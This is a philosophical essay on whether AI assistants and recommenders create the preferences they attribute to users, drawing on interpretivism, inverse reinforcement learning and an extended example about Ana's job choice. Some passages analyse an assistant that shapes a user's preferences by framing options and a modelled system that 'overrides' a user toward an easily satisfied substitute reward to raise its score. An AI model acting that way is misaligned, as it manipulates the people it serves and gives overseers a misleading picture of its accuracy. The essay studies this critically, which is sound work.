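# Whether an AI interpreter partly creates the preferences it attributes to its users

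## What it would mean for an interpreter to create a preference

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a person has a belief or a preference when the best interpretation of their behaviour and circumstances attributes it to them. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed its best-known forms, and they wrote mostly about human interpreters. Software now does some of this interpreting. A recommender ranks films by an estimate of what the viewer wants, and an AI assistant may keep a profile of its user and fit its answers to it. A *reading* is a system's attribution of a preference to a user, whether the system states the preference, stores it or only acts on it.

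An AI system's reading of a user's preferences can be wrong. It can also influence the user, who may then come to have the preference it described. Whether the system found that preference or helped create it depends on what a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Preferences and the evidence for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". The evaluation is subjective because it belongs to the agent, who may prefer X even if Y would be better for them. Being comparative distinguishes it from a desire, since a person can want both tea and coffee and still prefer one.

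Real preference rankings have gaps, though decision theorists usually assume that they are complete, meaning that a person ranks one of any two options higher or holds them equal. Someone who knows which of five objects she wants doesn't need to rank the other four. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, because the person already has a ranking that reflection would uncover. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. A few may never be filled, as when a person cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If an interpreter can help create a preference, it is most likely to do so where a gap could be filled in several ways.

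There are several kinds of evidence about preferences, and economists have relied most on choice. In the simplest version of their method, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from a set that also contains Y. But choices depend on circumstances and beliefs as well as on liking. In the encyclopedia's example, Erna, a polite dinner guest, declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it had there been an orange beside it. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win, and the obvious way to learn these is to ask. Their answers might be reports based on special access to their own minds, or just more behaviour to explain. Feelings are also evidence, and seem to shape some rankings without much reasoning. The last kind of evidence is considered judgements, the preferences a person would have after calm and careful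 thought with all the relevant information. Anyone who wants to help her has strong reason to be guided by these, but they are hard to work out from the preferences she has now.

Theorists dispute which of these is the preference itself. Behaviourists treat preferences as patterns in choice, while mentalists treat them as states of mind that lie behind choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues against that definition and denies that economics needs a definition of that kind. Interpretivists can avoid much of this dispute because they count choices, words and the rest as evidence, and look for the attribution that makes the best sense of the whole.

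### Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's

Davidson imagined a *radical interpreter*, someone who sets out to understand a speaker with no prior knowledge of her language or her beliefs. He cannot tell what her words mean until he knows what she believes, and vice versa. Suppose she says "Es regnet" while rain is falling. The interpreter can see little more than that she holds the sentence true at that time and place. He assumes that she is probably right about the weather in front of her, and guesses that the sentence is true when it is raining. He tests the guess on later occasions, adjusts his account of her words or of her beliefs when it fails, and continues until the two accounts fit each other and her behaviour.

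His opening assumption is an instance of the *principle of charity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into two assumptions, that the speaker's beliefs are largely coherent and that, in the most basic cases, they are about the things in the world that cause them. Any single attribution may be mistaken, but Davidson held that interpretation is impossible without the principle. He likewise held that transitivity (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z) is part of what "prefers" means, much as it is part of what "longer than" means. An interpreter who finds that Ana's preferences are circular would therefore have some reason to suspect his own reading first.

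Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a strategy for predicting behavior called the *intentional stance*. The interpreter treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On this account, a person really believes and desires whatever the "best (most predictive) interpretation" attributes to them. This test rules out some attributions. One could describe a lectern as wanting above all to stay where it is, but the description adds nothing to what everyone could already foresee. With people, the stance gives predictions that we could not in practice get any other way. Dennett insists that although anyone is free to take up the stance or not, its success or failure is an objective matter.

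The philosopher Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, says Davidson and Dennett share the view that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed *ideal interpreter* would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. The same formula can be written for preferences. The ideal interpreter is an imaginary figure who has all the relevant evidence and makes no errors. She can't be told the person's beliefs and preferences at the outset, or the formula would be empty. Dennett's ideal interpreter uses everyday methods with unlimited attention, whereas Davidson's works from much sparser data.

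An *actual interpreter*, such as a friend, a doctor or a piece of software, works from part of the evidence and makes mistakes, and what it does with its reading can change the person. Interpretivism in its usual form ties preferences to the ideal interpreter's verdict and gives no special authority to an actual interpreter. An AI assistant's reading is then correct if it matches that verdict and wrong otherwise. So interpretivism alone does not imply that an assistant creates the preferences it attributes. That conclusion needs a further premise, usually one about indeterminacy.

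### Indeterminacy

Interpretation is *indeterminate* when several readings fit all the facts equally well and nothing makes one of them the true one, so more evidence would not help. By contrast, a detective who cannot decide between two suspects is ignorant, because one of them did it and the detective lacks the evidence to tell which.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives Davidson's example of a speaker who regularly calls emeralds "blue". Her interpreter can suppose that she means green by the word and has true beliefs about emeralds, or that she means blue and has false ones. Either account works if the interpreter applies it consistently, and Davidson thought that nothing in the world favours one over the other. This did not alarm him, since Celsius and Fahrenheit also assign different numbers to the same temperature,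 and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal.

Dennett goes a little further and holds that two interpretations can tie for first place, and that in cases such as self-deception there may be no fact of the matter about exactly which desires a person has. He also thinks that radically different but equally good interpretations of creatures as complex as human beings are possible in theory but hardly matter in practice. The ties that matter are therefore probably limited to a particular question at a particular time.

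The thermometer comparison counts against the idea that an interpreter creates anything. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature. If two interpretations of a person differ only as those scales do, choosing one changes only how we describe her. An interpreter can settle something of consequence only if the interpretations imply different futures and the person is not yet set on either.

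### Ana and the two jobs

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to choose between two job offers. One is a four-day-a-week job at a small design studio, on a one-year contract. The other is a permanent full-time post at a hospital, with a pension. The assistant has two years of her messages to work from. In that time she has refused overtime three times and complained that she never sees her friends. She has also saved eight months' rent, and she stayed in a dull job longer than she liked because it was permanent. She has been sleeping badly since the winter.

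Ana's record fits the reading "she values free time most." On that reading, her refusals show what she cares about, and her savings are meant to buy her time later. The record also fits "she values security but is tired." In that case, her savings and dull job show what she cares about, and her refusals came from exhaustion. The two readings agree about nearly everything she has done so far, but they differ about what she would choose after a couple of months' rest.

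The assistant answers that free time clearly matters most to her, recommends the studio, and stores this reading in her profile. Ana takes the job. When she later asks about flats, evening courses or other openings, the assistant lists working hours and travel time first and contract terms near the end. A year later, Ana turns down a permanent post because the hours are long, and tells a friend that her time has always come first. Her choices now fit the reading well, and at least four explanations could account for this.

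The assistant may have *discovered* the preference. In that case, Ana already ranked free time above security and would have picked the studio even when well rested. An ideal interpreter would have said so a year ago. The assistant reached the same verdict on thin evidence, perhaps by luck, and the verdict was already correct before the assistant did anything else.

Or the assistant's reading may have *settled* something that was open. Suppose that a year ago nothing about Ana favoured either reading. Even what she would have done after a rest would have depended on trifles, such as which offer she reread first. An ideal interpreter would have reported a tie. The assistant's reading then broke the tie, and is part of what makes it true that Ana values free time most. Dennett describes something similar in people's own speech. To get what they want, people often have to ask for something more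 specific than they had in mind, and once they have asked, they acquire an interest in getting exactly that. His example is a customer who orders baked beans and whose waiter asks how many. In Ana's case the specific words came from the assistant. Anyone who thinks those words settled her preference has to explain why another party's words should bind her, and whether they could do so before she accepted them.

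In the third story, the assistant *caused* a new preference. A year ago Ana put security first, or had no ranking at all. She changed after hearing a confident description of herself, living with short weeks, and seeing every option sorted by hours. An ideal interpreter would correctly give different verdicts at the start and end of the year. Having a cause doesn't make the new preference less real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists parental influence, imitation and habit among the standard explanations of why preferences change. Ana's case is unusual because the assistant caused the preference by attributing it to her.

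Ana may also not have changed at all, and the assistant may only have produced a *misleading record*. In that case, she still puts security first. She turned down the permanent post because the summary she read mentioned the pension only in its last line, and her remark to her friend repeated a phrase she had seen many times. She would choose the job with the pension if the options were listed neutrally. Her choices over the year seem to confirm the preference the assistant attributed to her, but they mostly reflect how it arranged the options.

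The third and fourth stories both involve a *self-confirming reading*, which later behaviour fits because a system stated it or acted on it. The reading becomes true in the third story but stays false in the fourth. The log could be identical in all four stories. Real cases may also combine them. For example, an assistant might detect a weak leaning, strengthen it, and then exaggerate it in its records.

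### Two claims that need different arguments

The second and third stories rest on different claims, but they are easy to confuse because in both the assistant is responsible for Ana having a preference at the end of the year that she did not have at the start. The *constitutive claim* is that a reading is part of what makes it true that the person has the preference. The *causal claim* is that a reading changes the person so that they come to have the preference.

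Dennett describes realists about the mind as people who liken having a belief to having a virus, an internal matter about which observers make better or worse guesses. A realist of that sort can accept the causal claim. A nurse with a contaminated needle may give a patient a virus, and it is still a fact that the patient has it. An experiment can provide evidence for the causal claim by comparing users who receive one reading with similar users who receive another or none, and by checking whether any difference lasts once the system stops arranging their options.

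No experiment of this kind could establish the constitutive claim. If Ana changed after the reading, a realist will say that the reading altered her, and the data will fit that description. The constitutive claim needs an argument about the concept of preference, and that argument must show two things. First, it must show that the facts about Ana did not settle which job she preferred, and not just that the assistant knew too little to tell. Second, it must show why an actual interpreter's verdict should settle the matter, when one could instead say that Ana had no preference between the jobs. Interpretivism does not show the second by itself. As Byrne points out, an "if and only if" formula links the preference with the ideal interpreter's verdict but gives no reason to think that the verdict makes the preference exist.

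The causal and constitutive claims overlap in one case. Once Ana has read the assistant's answer, it is part of her circumstances, and an ideal interpreter who considers her afterwards must take it into account. If the interpreter's verdict changes because Ana now reasons and acts differently, that is the causal claim in interpretivist terms. The constitutive claim is distinct only if the assistant's interpretation helps determine what Ana prefers apart from the changes it causes.

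### Who holds what, and why it matters for AI

Dennett allows that rival readings of a person can tie, which leaves room for the view that a reading can settle what was open. Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston's notion of judgement-dependence, on which suitable judgements fix whether a concept applies, would make that view precise. Byrne argues that people can have beliefs no interpreter could recover, which fits best with the opposing view that a reading is right or wrong whatever the interpreter says. David Lewis is closer to Byrne than to Davidson, since he asked how the physical facts about a person determine her beliefs and desires, and used the interpreter mainly to pose the question. Tadeusz Zawidzki and Victoria McGeer emphasize mindshaping, the process by which people grow into the mental states and norms that others attribute to them. Among writers on AI, Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences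 as an (instinctive) stance*, argues that "agent A has preferences R" is a stance somebody takes toward A for a purpose, not a fact about the world.

Armstrong's argument bears directly on systems that are supposed to serve what people want. Dennett's stance is meant for prediction, and Armstrong separates this from finding out which preferences to satisfy. A person who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. The two descriptions yield the same predictions but call for opposite kinds of help. In Ana's milder case, both readings might predict her next few months equally well, but one is a reason to find her more free time and the other a reason to find her a permanent contract and a holiday.

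Developers often judge such systems by how well they predict a user's choices or how satisfied the user reports being. The assistant could score well on both measures in all four of Ana's stories. If it discovered her preference, the score is deserved, and more data should improve it further. If it settled the matter, there was no right answer for it to find, and the pressing question is who should have settled it. A system that causes preferences could raise its score by making people easier to satisfy, even if no one intended that. And if the record is misleading, Ana keeps missing out on the job she would have wanted while the assistant's measured accuracy improves.

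## The view that a reading can settle what was open

The argument for the constitutive claim starts from indeterminacy, where several readings of a person's preferences fit her equally well. Preferences get their content from interpretation, so no further fact makes one of these readings right. If she then accepts one and lives by it, that reading becomes right and is part of what makes it true that she has the preference. On this view, when the assistant told Ana she valued free time most, its answer was neither right nor wrong, but it became right once she accepted it and lived by it.

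Several writers supply parts of this argument, but none defends all of it. A mathematical result supports the claim about ties. The claim about content comes from Davidson's later work. The idea that a judgement can settle a fact about a mind comes from Crispin Wright, though he was writing about a different judge.

### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's preferences from her behavior. Her *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, and her *policy* π lists what she would do in every situation. Most of these methods assume that people pursue their rewards perfectly or with only random errors. Because real people err systematically, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) adds a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into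 a policy and contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π.

They then assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she has never met, so further watching can teach it nothing. The observer still cannot recover her reward function, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless.

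Negating both the planner and the reward gives a less contrived rival. The negated planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the minus signs cancel. Suppose Maya always takes tea when the choice is tea or coffee. One description gives tea a reward of 1 and coffee 0, and has her pick the option with the higher reward. The other gives tea −1 and coffee 0, and has her pick the option with the lower reward. Both always predict tea. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two theories of gravity that agreed this completely would be interchangeable, but an assistant trying to satisfy Maya's preferences would bring her tea under the first description and coffee under the second.

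When several theories fit the data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Adding two minus signs to a program for one pair turns it into a program for its negation, so simplicity barely separates the two. Some of the simplest pairs are also absurd. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex, another a person who wants at every moment exactly what she does, and a third a person who unfailingly does what she hates. A sensible description has to record the person's particular biases, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but only as a conjecture, that this makes the description longer. They prove their other claims, given a reasonable choice of programming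 language.

People interpret one another every day without this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. Armstrong later traced these assumptions to an evolved "empathy machine" that lets us model others as like ourselves. Human goals and human ways of predicting people evolved together, so the ordinary reading of a person also tends to predict her behavior well, and it feels like a plain fact about her. An observer without that machinery might perfectly predict everything humans do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong."

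The assumptions also vary. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions can change how a person assesses her own values. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that any split of a policy into planner and reward carries information about whoever made the split, including their culture and even their recent history. This is the most useful part of the result for the constitutive view because it implies that the interpreter contributes to every reading, though it doesn't by itself show that this contribution is part of the truth about the person.

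The result also proves too much, because it leaves Maya's taste for tea as open as Ana's choice of job, and hardly anyone thinks Maya's taste is open. Interpretivists exclude the perverse description of Maya from the start, since charity requires interpreters to find people mostly sensible. The ties that matter are between descriptions that charity does not exclude.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, think that charitable interpretation can leave more than one interpretation of a speaker open. If three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence each interpret the same speaker charitably, they will interpret her differently. Davidson and Lewis hoped that decision theory would reduce the number of possible interpretations. If a speaker's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a theorem by Ethan Bolker shows that one can deduce numerical degrees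 of belief and desire that represent her. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that on existing versions of decision theory the procedure leaves the correct interpretation open, does not apply to ordinary people, or uses information that the interpreter could not have. Their conclusion does not support the constitutive view, because they assume that there is a fact about what the speaker believes and wants, and they count the surplus of interpretations as a failure of interpretivism.

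Evidence about what someone wants can also come from inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and be working out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both readings. If we could examine the procedure in her head and found that it estimated the odds from the cards, we would say she wanted the money. We would first have to know what the parts of the procedure stand for, which brings back some of the original problem. Still, other facts may favour one of two readings that fit the behaviour equally well. Byrne observes that neither Dennett nor Davidson thinks an interpreter has to look inside the head, so their versions of interpretivism will leave ties that inner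 evidence might break.

### What people say and what they reward

If a person's behavior doesn't settle what she prefers, asking her might. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said they valued with how they scored actual answers, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants rated how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 scored answers from 21 models.

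People's stated priorities were a poor guide to which features of a text earned high scores. The researchers chose a measurable stand-in for each quality, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for "factual". People who gave a quality higher priority put an average of only 0.09 points more weight on its stand-in, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey did not cover, had the strongest link to scores. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, with the other measured features held equal. A statistical model of the participants as a group put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order, and adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve its predictions of individual choices.

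At least part of the mismatch probably came from the stand-ins, because other results in the same study count against the conclusion that many participants had no settled preferences. When Chen and colleagues measured the qualities by how other participants perceived each language model, stated priorities did match the scores. People who put relatively more weight on a quality gave higher scores to the models that others found strong in it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight in later ones.

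The study also found stable differences between people, especially in their taste for long answers, but could not reliably estimate them for individuals. Estimates from two halves of the same participant's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. The researchers then simulated participants whose tastes really did differ by the estimated amount, and the correlations stayed below 0.05. An interpreter with six conversations should therefore expect to learn little about one person's tastes, even when those tastes are real. Much of what looks like a tie in an assistant's data may reflect too little evidence about a real preference, rather than a preference that is indeterminate.

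### Whether content requires a second person

Even a genuine tie gives an interpreter no authority, because the person might have no preference between the options. The constitutive view therefore needs interpretation to do more than describe her preferences. Davidson came close to this view. In "The Second Person" (in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001), he argues that nobody could have thoughts without another creature who responds to them.

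His argument begins with a dog that hears a bell, gets food, and soon salivates at the sound. We say that the dog responds to the bell, but we could equally say that it responds to the vibration of the air near its ears or to the firing of its nerves, since either would make it salivate even without a bell. Nothing about the dog alone makes the bell the right choice. We pick the bell because we find its rings similar to each other, and the dog's responses similar too.

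A child who is learning to say "table" presents the same problem. The child and the adult each find tables similar, and the adult also finds the child's responses to tables similar. A line from the child and a line from the adult meet at the table, which makes the table, rather than the light on the child's retina, the thing the child responds to. Davidson calls this three-way relation *triangulation*. He stresses that without a second creature "there can be no answer to the question" of what the first one responds to, so the problem isn't one of finding the answer.

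Thought also requires each party to know that the other has the same object in mind, and for that they must communicate. Davidson extends this conclusion from language to belief, intention and the other attitudes. It covers preferences too, because someone who prefers tea to coffee must be able to think about tea. This looks promising for the constitutive view, because Davidson's second creature really exists, unlike the ideal interpreter, and helps to give thoughts their content instead of merely detecting it.

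But triangulation yields much less than the view requires. It explains how a thought comes to be about tea, but not why someone prefers tea to coffee. Two sisters who learned both words together from their mother may have opposite tastes. Even if a person needs someone else in order to have thoughts at all, the other person's opinion doesn't decide what she prefers. An adult also met that condition in childhood, long before any software began to interpret her.

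Davidson also allows for plenty of error by interpreters. Everything a speaker has said so far fits endlessly many possible languages, which differ only over sentences she has not yet uttered, but he does not let the interpreter choose among them. How she would use those sentences depends on her dispositions, which he calls "real features of brains and muscles", and an interpreter who expects something else is mistaken. Successful communication depends on her listener understanding her as she intended.

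Critics doubt that the second person is necessary. Verheggen, in *Davidson's second person* (1997), argues that Davidson did not establish the point, though he supplied much of the material for a better argument. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, imagines someone who thinks she sees a man on a hillside, then walks closer and finds a withered tree. She has discovered her own error without help, so the idea of being wrong may not depend on talking to anyone. Ludwig adds that having a concept is a matter of what a person can do with it, in which case the mere ability to communicate might be enough.

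There is also some doubt about whether a second person would solve the problem. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, points out that two people watching television share many causes of what they see, from the light in front of the screen to the screen, the cable box, and so on back to the Big Bang. A solitary person can also look at a table, turn away and look again, and so respond repeatedly to similar causes. Verheggen's later version of the argument addresses this by having the speakers themselves fix what they are thinking about, as they come to recognise that they are responding to the same thing. If that version succeeds, a person contributes at least as much to the content of her thoughts as anyone who interprets her. A recommender that silently reorders a list of films would contribute nothing, because it doesn't communicate with the viewer in the way the argument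 requires.

An actual interpreter's purposes might still break the ties that the facts leave, since Dennett's stance is a tool and a tool's usefulness depends on who is using it. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that the interpreter's particular interests should have no such role. If a lion and the human interpreting it care about different things, the correct interpretation must be sensitive to the lion's interests. The philosopher Robert Williams also sees a circle, because what each person believes would depend on some interpreter's projects and beliefs, which would in turn depend on how others interpret that interpreter. The objection about interests applies with some force to commercial software. The company behind a recommender may want people to watch for longer, which has no obvious bearing on what any viewer prefers.

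### Whose judgement could settle the matter

Crispin Wright asks, for various subjects, whether our best judgements *track* the facts or *determine* them. Someone who carefully measures a square table in good light will judge correctly that it is square, because it is square whatever she judges and she is well placed to notice. Being red, however, may amount to no more than looking red to normal viewers in good light. If so, red, unlike square, is a judgement-dependent concept.

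This idea would be empty without restrictions on what counts as a best judgement. "Best" cannot just mean "made under whatever conditions guarantee the truth", because then every concept would pass. It must also be possible to tell whether the conditions are good without first settling the fact in dispute.

Wright applies the idea to intentions, and the judge is the person who has them. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wright (2000) describes a person's impressions of her own mental states as groundless but authoritative. If Maya says that she intends to go to the cinema tonight, it would be odd to ask for her evidence and odder still to overrule her without some special reason. Wright proposes that her own judgement fixes what she intends when she is attentive, understands the question and is not deceiving herself, whereas on an older picture of the mind, her authority comes from a kind of inner observation.

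The constitutive view needs an account like Wright's, which shows how a judgement could settle a fact about a mind and not just report it. But Wright gives that authority to the user. Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson have one person interpreting another, while in a first-personal account like Wright's the interpreter is the subject herself. An assistant's reading is not groundless, since it rests on the user's messages and past choices, and she would normally expect to be able to correct it. *Davidson on Pure Intending* argues that even the later Davidson held a first-person account much like Wright's. If so, those who think an AI interpreter can settle a user's preferences cannot rely on Davidson, the philosopher most likely to support them.

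A defender of this view could fall back on a joint account, in which the assistant proposes a description and the user settles what was open by thinking it over and agreeing. The reading matters on this account, since she might never have formed the preference without it. But it only prompts her judgement, as a friend's remark or a line in a novel could, and the preference becomes hers because she accepts it.

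Even when a person accepts a reading, the circumstances in which she accepts it matter. Wright's conditions exclude self-deception. Should they also exclude agreeing with a description because a confident assistant has repeated it for months? If so, readings will have the least power to settle a preference in the cases where they influence people most. If not, whoever talks to a person most can use her authority over her own mind for their own ends.

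Preferences are also less up to us than intentions are. To intend to take the train, a person has to do little more than decide to take it. But someone who sincerely judges that she prefers trains, yet is miserable on every train journey and pays extra to fly, has probably misjudged herself. A person's own judgment can settle what she prefers only where her choices and feelings leave the question open. The constitutive view can accept that limit because it applies only to those cases.

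Wright's account of intention has problems of its own. Miller (2008), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence of it would equally show that shape is judgement-dependent, although Wright's distinction assumes that it isn't. Paul Boghossian objects that judgements themselves have content that needs explaining. To judge that she intends to go to the cinema, Maya must already have a thought with a definite content. If judgements give thoughts their content, something has to give that judgement its content too.

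### Whether predictive success can make a reading true

Under Dennett's test, which favours the most predictive interpretation, an AI interpreter can also settle what was open without relying on the user's own judgement. Suppose that in January two readings fit a viewer's record equally well. Either she likes documentaries or she likes anything short, and so far all the documentaries she has watched have been short. A recommender adopts the first reading and fills her screen with documentaries of every length. By December she has watched a great many, some three hours long. Because the recommender has made her easier to predict, "she likes documentaries" now predicts her choices better than the other reading does, so by Dennett's test it appears to be true.

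A system that tries only to satisfy people can have an incentive to do something similar. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model a system that may leave a person alone or *override* her, so that she pursues a substitute reward of the system's choosing. The system gives only a tiny probability, ε, to the hypothesis that she really wants the substitute once it has overridden her. It then compares two quantities:

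- if it leaves her alone, the best possible score on her original reward;
- if it overrides her, ε × (the best possible score on the substitute) + (1 − ε) × (the score on her original reward while she pursues the substitute).

Since the system picks the substitute, it can pick one that is very easy to satisfy. Suppose, for illustration, that her original reward can reach at most 10 and the substitute 100, and that pursuing the substitute still earns 9.5 on the original. If ε is 1%, overriding her has an expected score of 1 + 9.405, or about 10.4, which is higher than 10 even though the system assigns a 99% probability to her not wanting the substitute.

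The standard reply to the argument from predictive success is that it relies on too few predictions. Dennett requires a person's behaviour to be *reliably* predictable, which should include choices she never gets to make. Similarly, Ludwig says that Davidson's interpreter needs a theory that explains both what a person did and what she would do in a variety of circumstances that have not arisen.

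The viewer's record for the year contains only choices from screens that the recommender filled. If she would pick a short comedy from a shuffled screen, the reading reflects the effect of the screens and little about her. If she would still pick documentaries from a shuffled screen, or at a friend's house a year after cancelling her subscription, the reading passes Dennett's test. Then either she has changed or she liked documentaries all along. Either way, the reading's truth depends on her dispositions, and the recommender at most altered them, which is the causal claim.

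However, Armstrong and Mindermann's model also shows a limit to this reply. The policy in their model covers every situation, including unmade choices and choices under the system's influence, yet three descriptions fit it equally well. In the first, the person acts rationally throughout but wants something different when the system overrides her. In the second, she wants the same thing throughout, and the override stops her from pursuing it. In the third, the override changes what she wants and destroys her ability to pursue it, but by coincidence she still does exactly what her new wants require. Unmade choices can therefore show that a reading fits only a rigged screen, but not whether someone who acts differently under a system's influence has a new preference or is failing to act on her old one.

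Armstrong and Mindermann favour the description in which her wants stay the same, because they find it very unlikely that a person's real reward would change to match whatever a system had made her do. That is a normative assumption in their sense. They also admit that their definition of overriding is crude. It covers any action that puts a person in a situation where her choices serve her reward badly, so a system that merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her. It does not capture mental integrity or self-determination.

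This gives the constitutive view its strongest remaining argument. If all her choices, actual and hypothetical, don't settle whether she has a new preference or a frustrated old one, then perhaps a judgement has to. On Wright's account, she would have to make that judgement herself, under good conditions, presumably when the system was not arranging her options. The system's reading is a poor substitute because it is one of the things she would be judging.

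## The view that a reading is right or wrong whatever the interpreter says

Most philosophers of mind would deny that an assistant's verdict can settle what Ana prefers. On their view, she already either ranks free time and security in some way or has no ranking, and the assistant is right or wrong about that. They disagree about what makes a reading correct. Many interpretivists say it must match the verdict of an ideal interpreter. The philosopher Devin Curry says Ana must fit a real interpreter's idea of what it is to have the preference, whatever that interpreter concludes about her. Realists say the preference is a state inside her that exists before anyone tries to read it.

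Nearly all of this debate is about belief, but most of the arguments also apply to preferences, because the same writers usually treat belief and desire alike.

### Ties and the ideal interpreter

In full, Byrne's formula for any person x and any belief p is:

- x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter, if there were one with the right information about x, would be disposed to attribute that belief to x.

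Interpretivists take this to be *a priori*, meaning that we could know it just by reflecting on the concept of belief.

Under the formula, what a person believes does not depend on who is interpreting them. Byrne compares it with the idea that something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it to be good. On that account, a person from another society who disagrees with the impartial observer is mistaken. Likewise, an assistant that disagrees with the ideal interpreter about Ana is mistaken.

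If Byrne is right, indeterminacy does not give the assistant more freedom in what it attributes to users. Byrne considers two people who are exact physical copies of each other, in identical surroundings, when it is indeterminate whether either of them holds some belief. An interpreter could not attribute the belief to one and deny it to the other, Byrne argues, because the ideal interpreter would say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have it.

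This counts against the idea that an assistant can break a tie by declaring one reading correct. If Ana's case was a tie when she asked about the two jobs, the assistant gave a definite answer to a question that had none, so it was wrong, just as it would have been if she had clearly preferred security. If Ana later comes to value free time most, the ideal interpreter's verdict changes too, but the assistant's answer was still wrong at the time. The assistant could have avoided the mistake by telling her that her record supported both readings and that she might not have made up her mind.

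### When interpretation changes the person

The formula describes what an interpreter would say if there were one, and this causes trouble when her presence would change what the person believes. Byrne imagines a man with astonishing powers of perception who believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter started to watch him, however discreetly, he would notice and give up the belief, so no interpreter who watched him could ever find it. She would presumably conclude that he believes someone is interpreting him. The formula then implies that he believes this now, even though he is alone and sure that nobody is observing him.

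Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake the *conditional fallacy* and found it in the work of many well-known philosophers. The mistake is to define what something is like now by what it would be like under some test, when the test itself might change it. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Mark Johnston gives the example of a shy chameleon that is green and sits in the dark. It can sense when someone is about to look at it, and it instantly blushes red. If "green" meant "would look green if someone looked", the chameleon would not count as green even while it sat unseen in the dark.

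Ana is exhausted and may want a holiday now, even though she would not choose one after two months' rest. It would therefore be the same mistake to define what she really wants as whatever she would choose after that rest.

Crispin Wright repairs the formula by moving the test to the front, in what he calls a *provisional equation*. If there were an ideal interpreter with the right information about x, then x would believe that p if and only if she would be disposed to attribute that belief to him. This compares her verdict with what he would believe while she was there. The man with astonishing perception would then believe that someone was interpreting him, and she would correctly attribute that belief to him.

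Wright acknowledges that the repair is limited, because a provisional equation covers only people whom someone is interpreting and implies nothing about what the man believes while he is alone. Byrne adds that it fails for a believer who gives off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby, since an interpreter would misjudge him even when she was present. We cannot avoid this by asking what he would believe without the rays, because certain beliefs might produce them.

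For an AI system, the choice between the two formulas matters a good deal. One compares the assistant's reading with Ana as she is once it has read her, and the other with Ana as she would be if it had not. Suppose that Ana is easily led and adopts whatever ranking a confident adviser describes. She will value free time most if the assistant says she does, or security if it says that instead. Both answers are correct of Ana as read, so the comparison gives the assistant no basis for choosing between them. If Ana is contrary and drops any preference that someone attributes to her, every definite answer is wrong. A provisional equation does not help in either case, because it allows for changes caused by the interpreter's presence, whereas these are caused by the interpreter announcing a verdict.

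A better standard relies on a difference between Dennett's interpreter and Davidson's. Dennett's has to see the person, if only through hidden cameras. Davidson's works from a description of the evidence, and Byrne grants for the sake of argument that she could do so without ever leaving her laboratory. We can imagine giving this interpreter the facts about Ana on the day before the assistant answered, and again a year later, and asking what Ana preferred on each date. None of the interpreter's conclusions would reach Ana. The standard for the first date is then what Ana preferred before the assistant read her, and the standard for the second is what she preferred after the reading and everything else that had affected her by then.

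But it is hard to say what facts this interpreter should have. Byrne describes someone who walks alone through a forest, notices a rabbit in the grass, shows no sign of it, and soon forgets. The walker believed there was a rabbit ahead, and would have told a passing hunter about it. An interpreter who knew only what the walker did would miss the belief. To find it, she would need to know what the walker would have done in situations that never arose. Neither an ordinary person interpreting a friend nor an anthropologist among strangers knows many such facts. Byrne concludes that both Dennett's and Davidson's versions of interpretivism fail.

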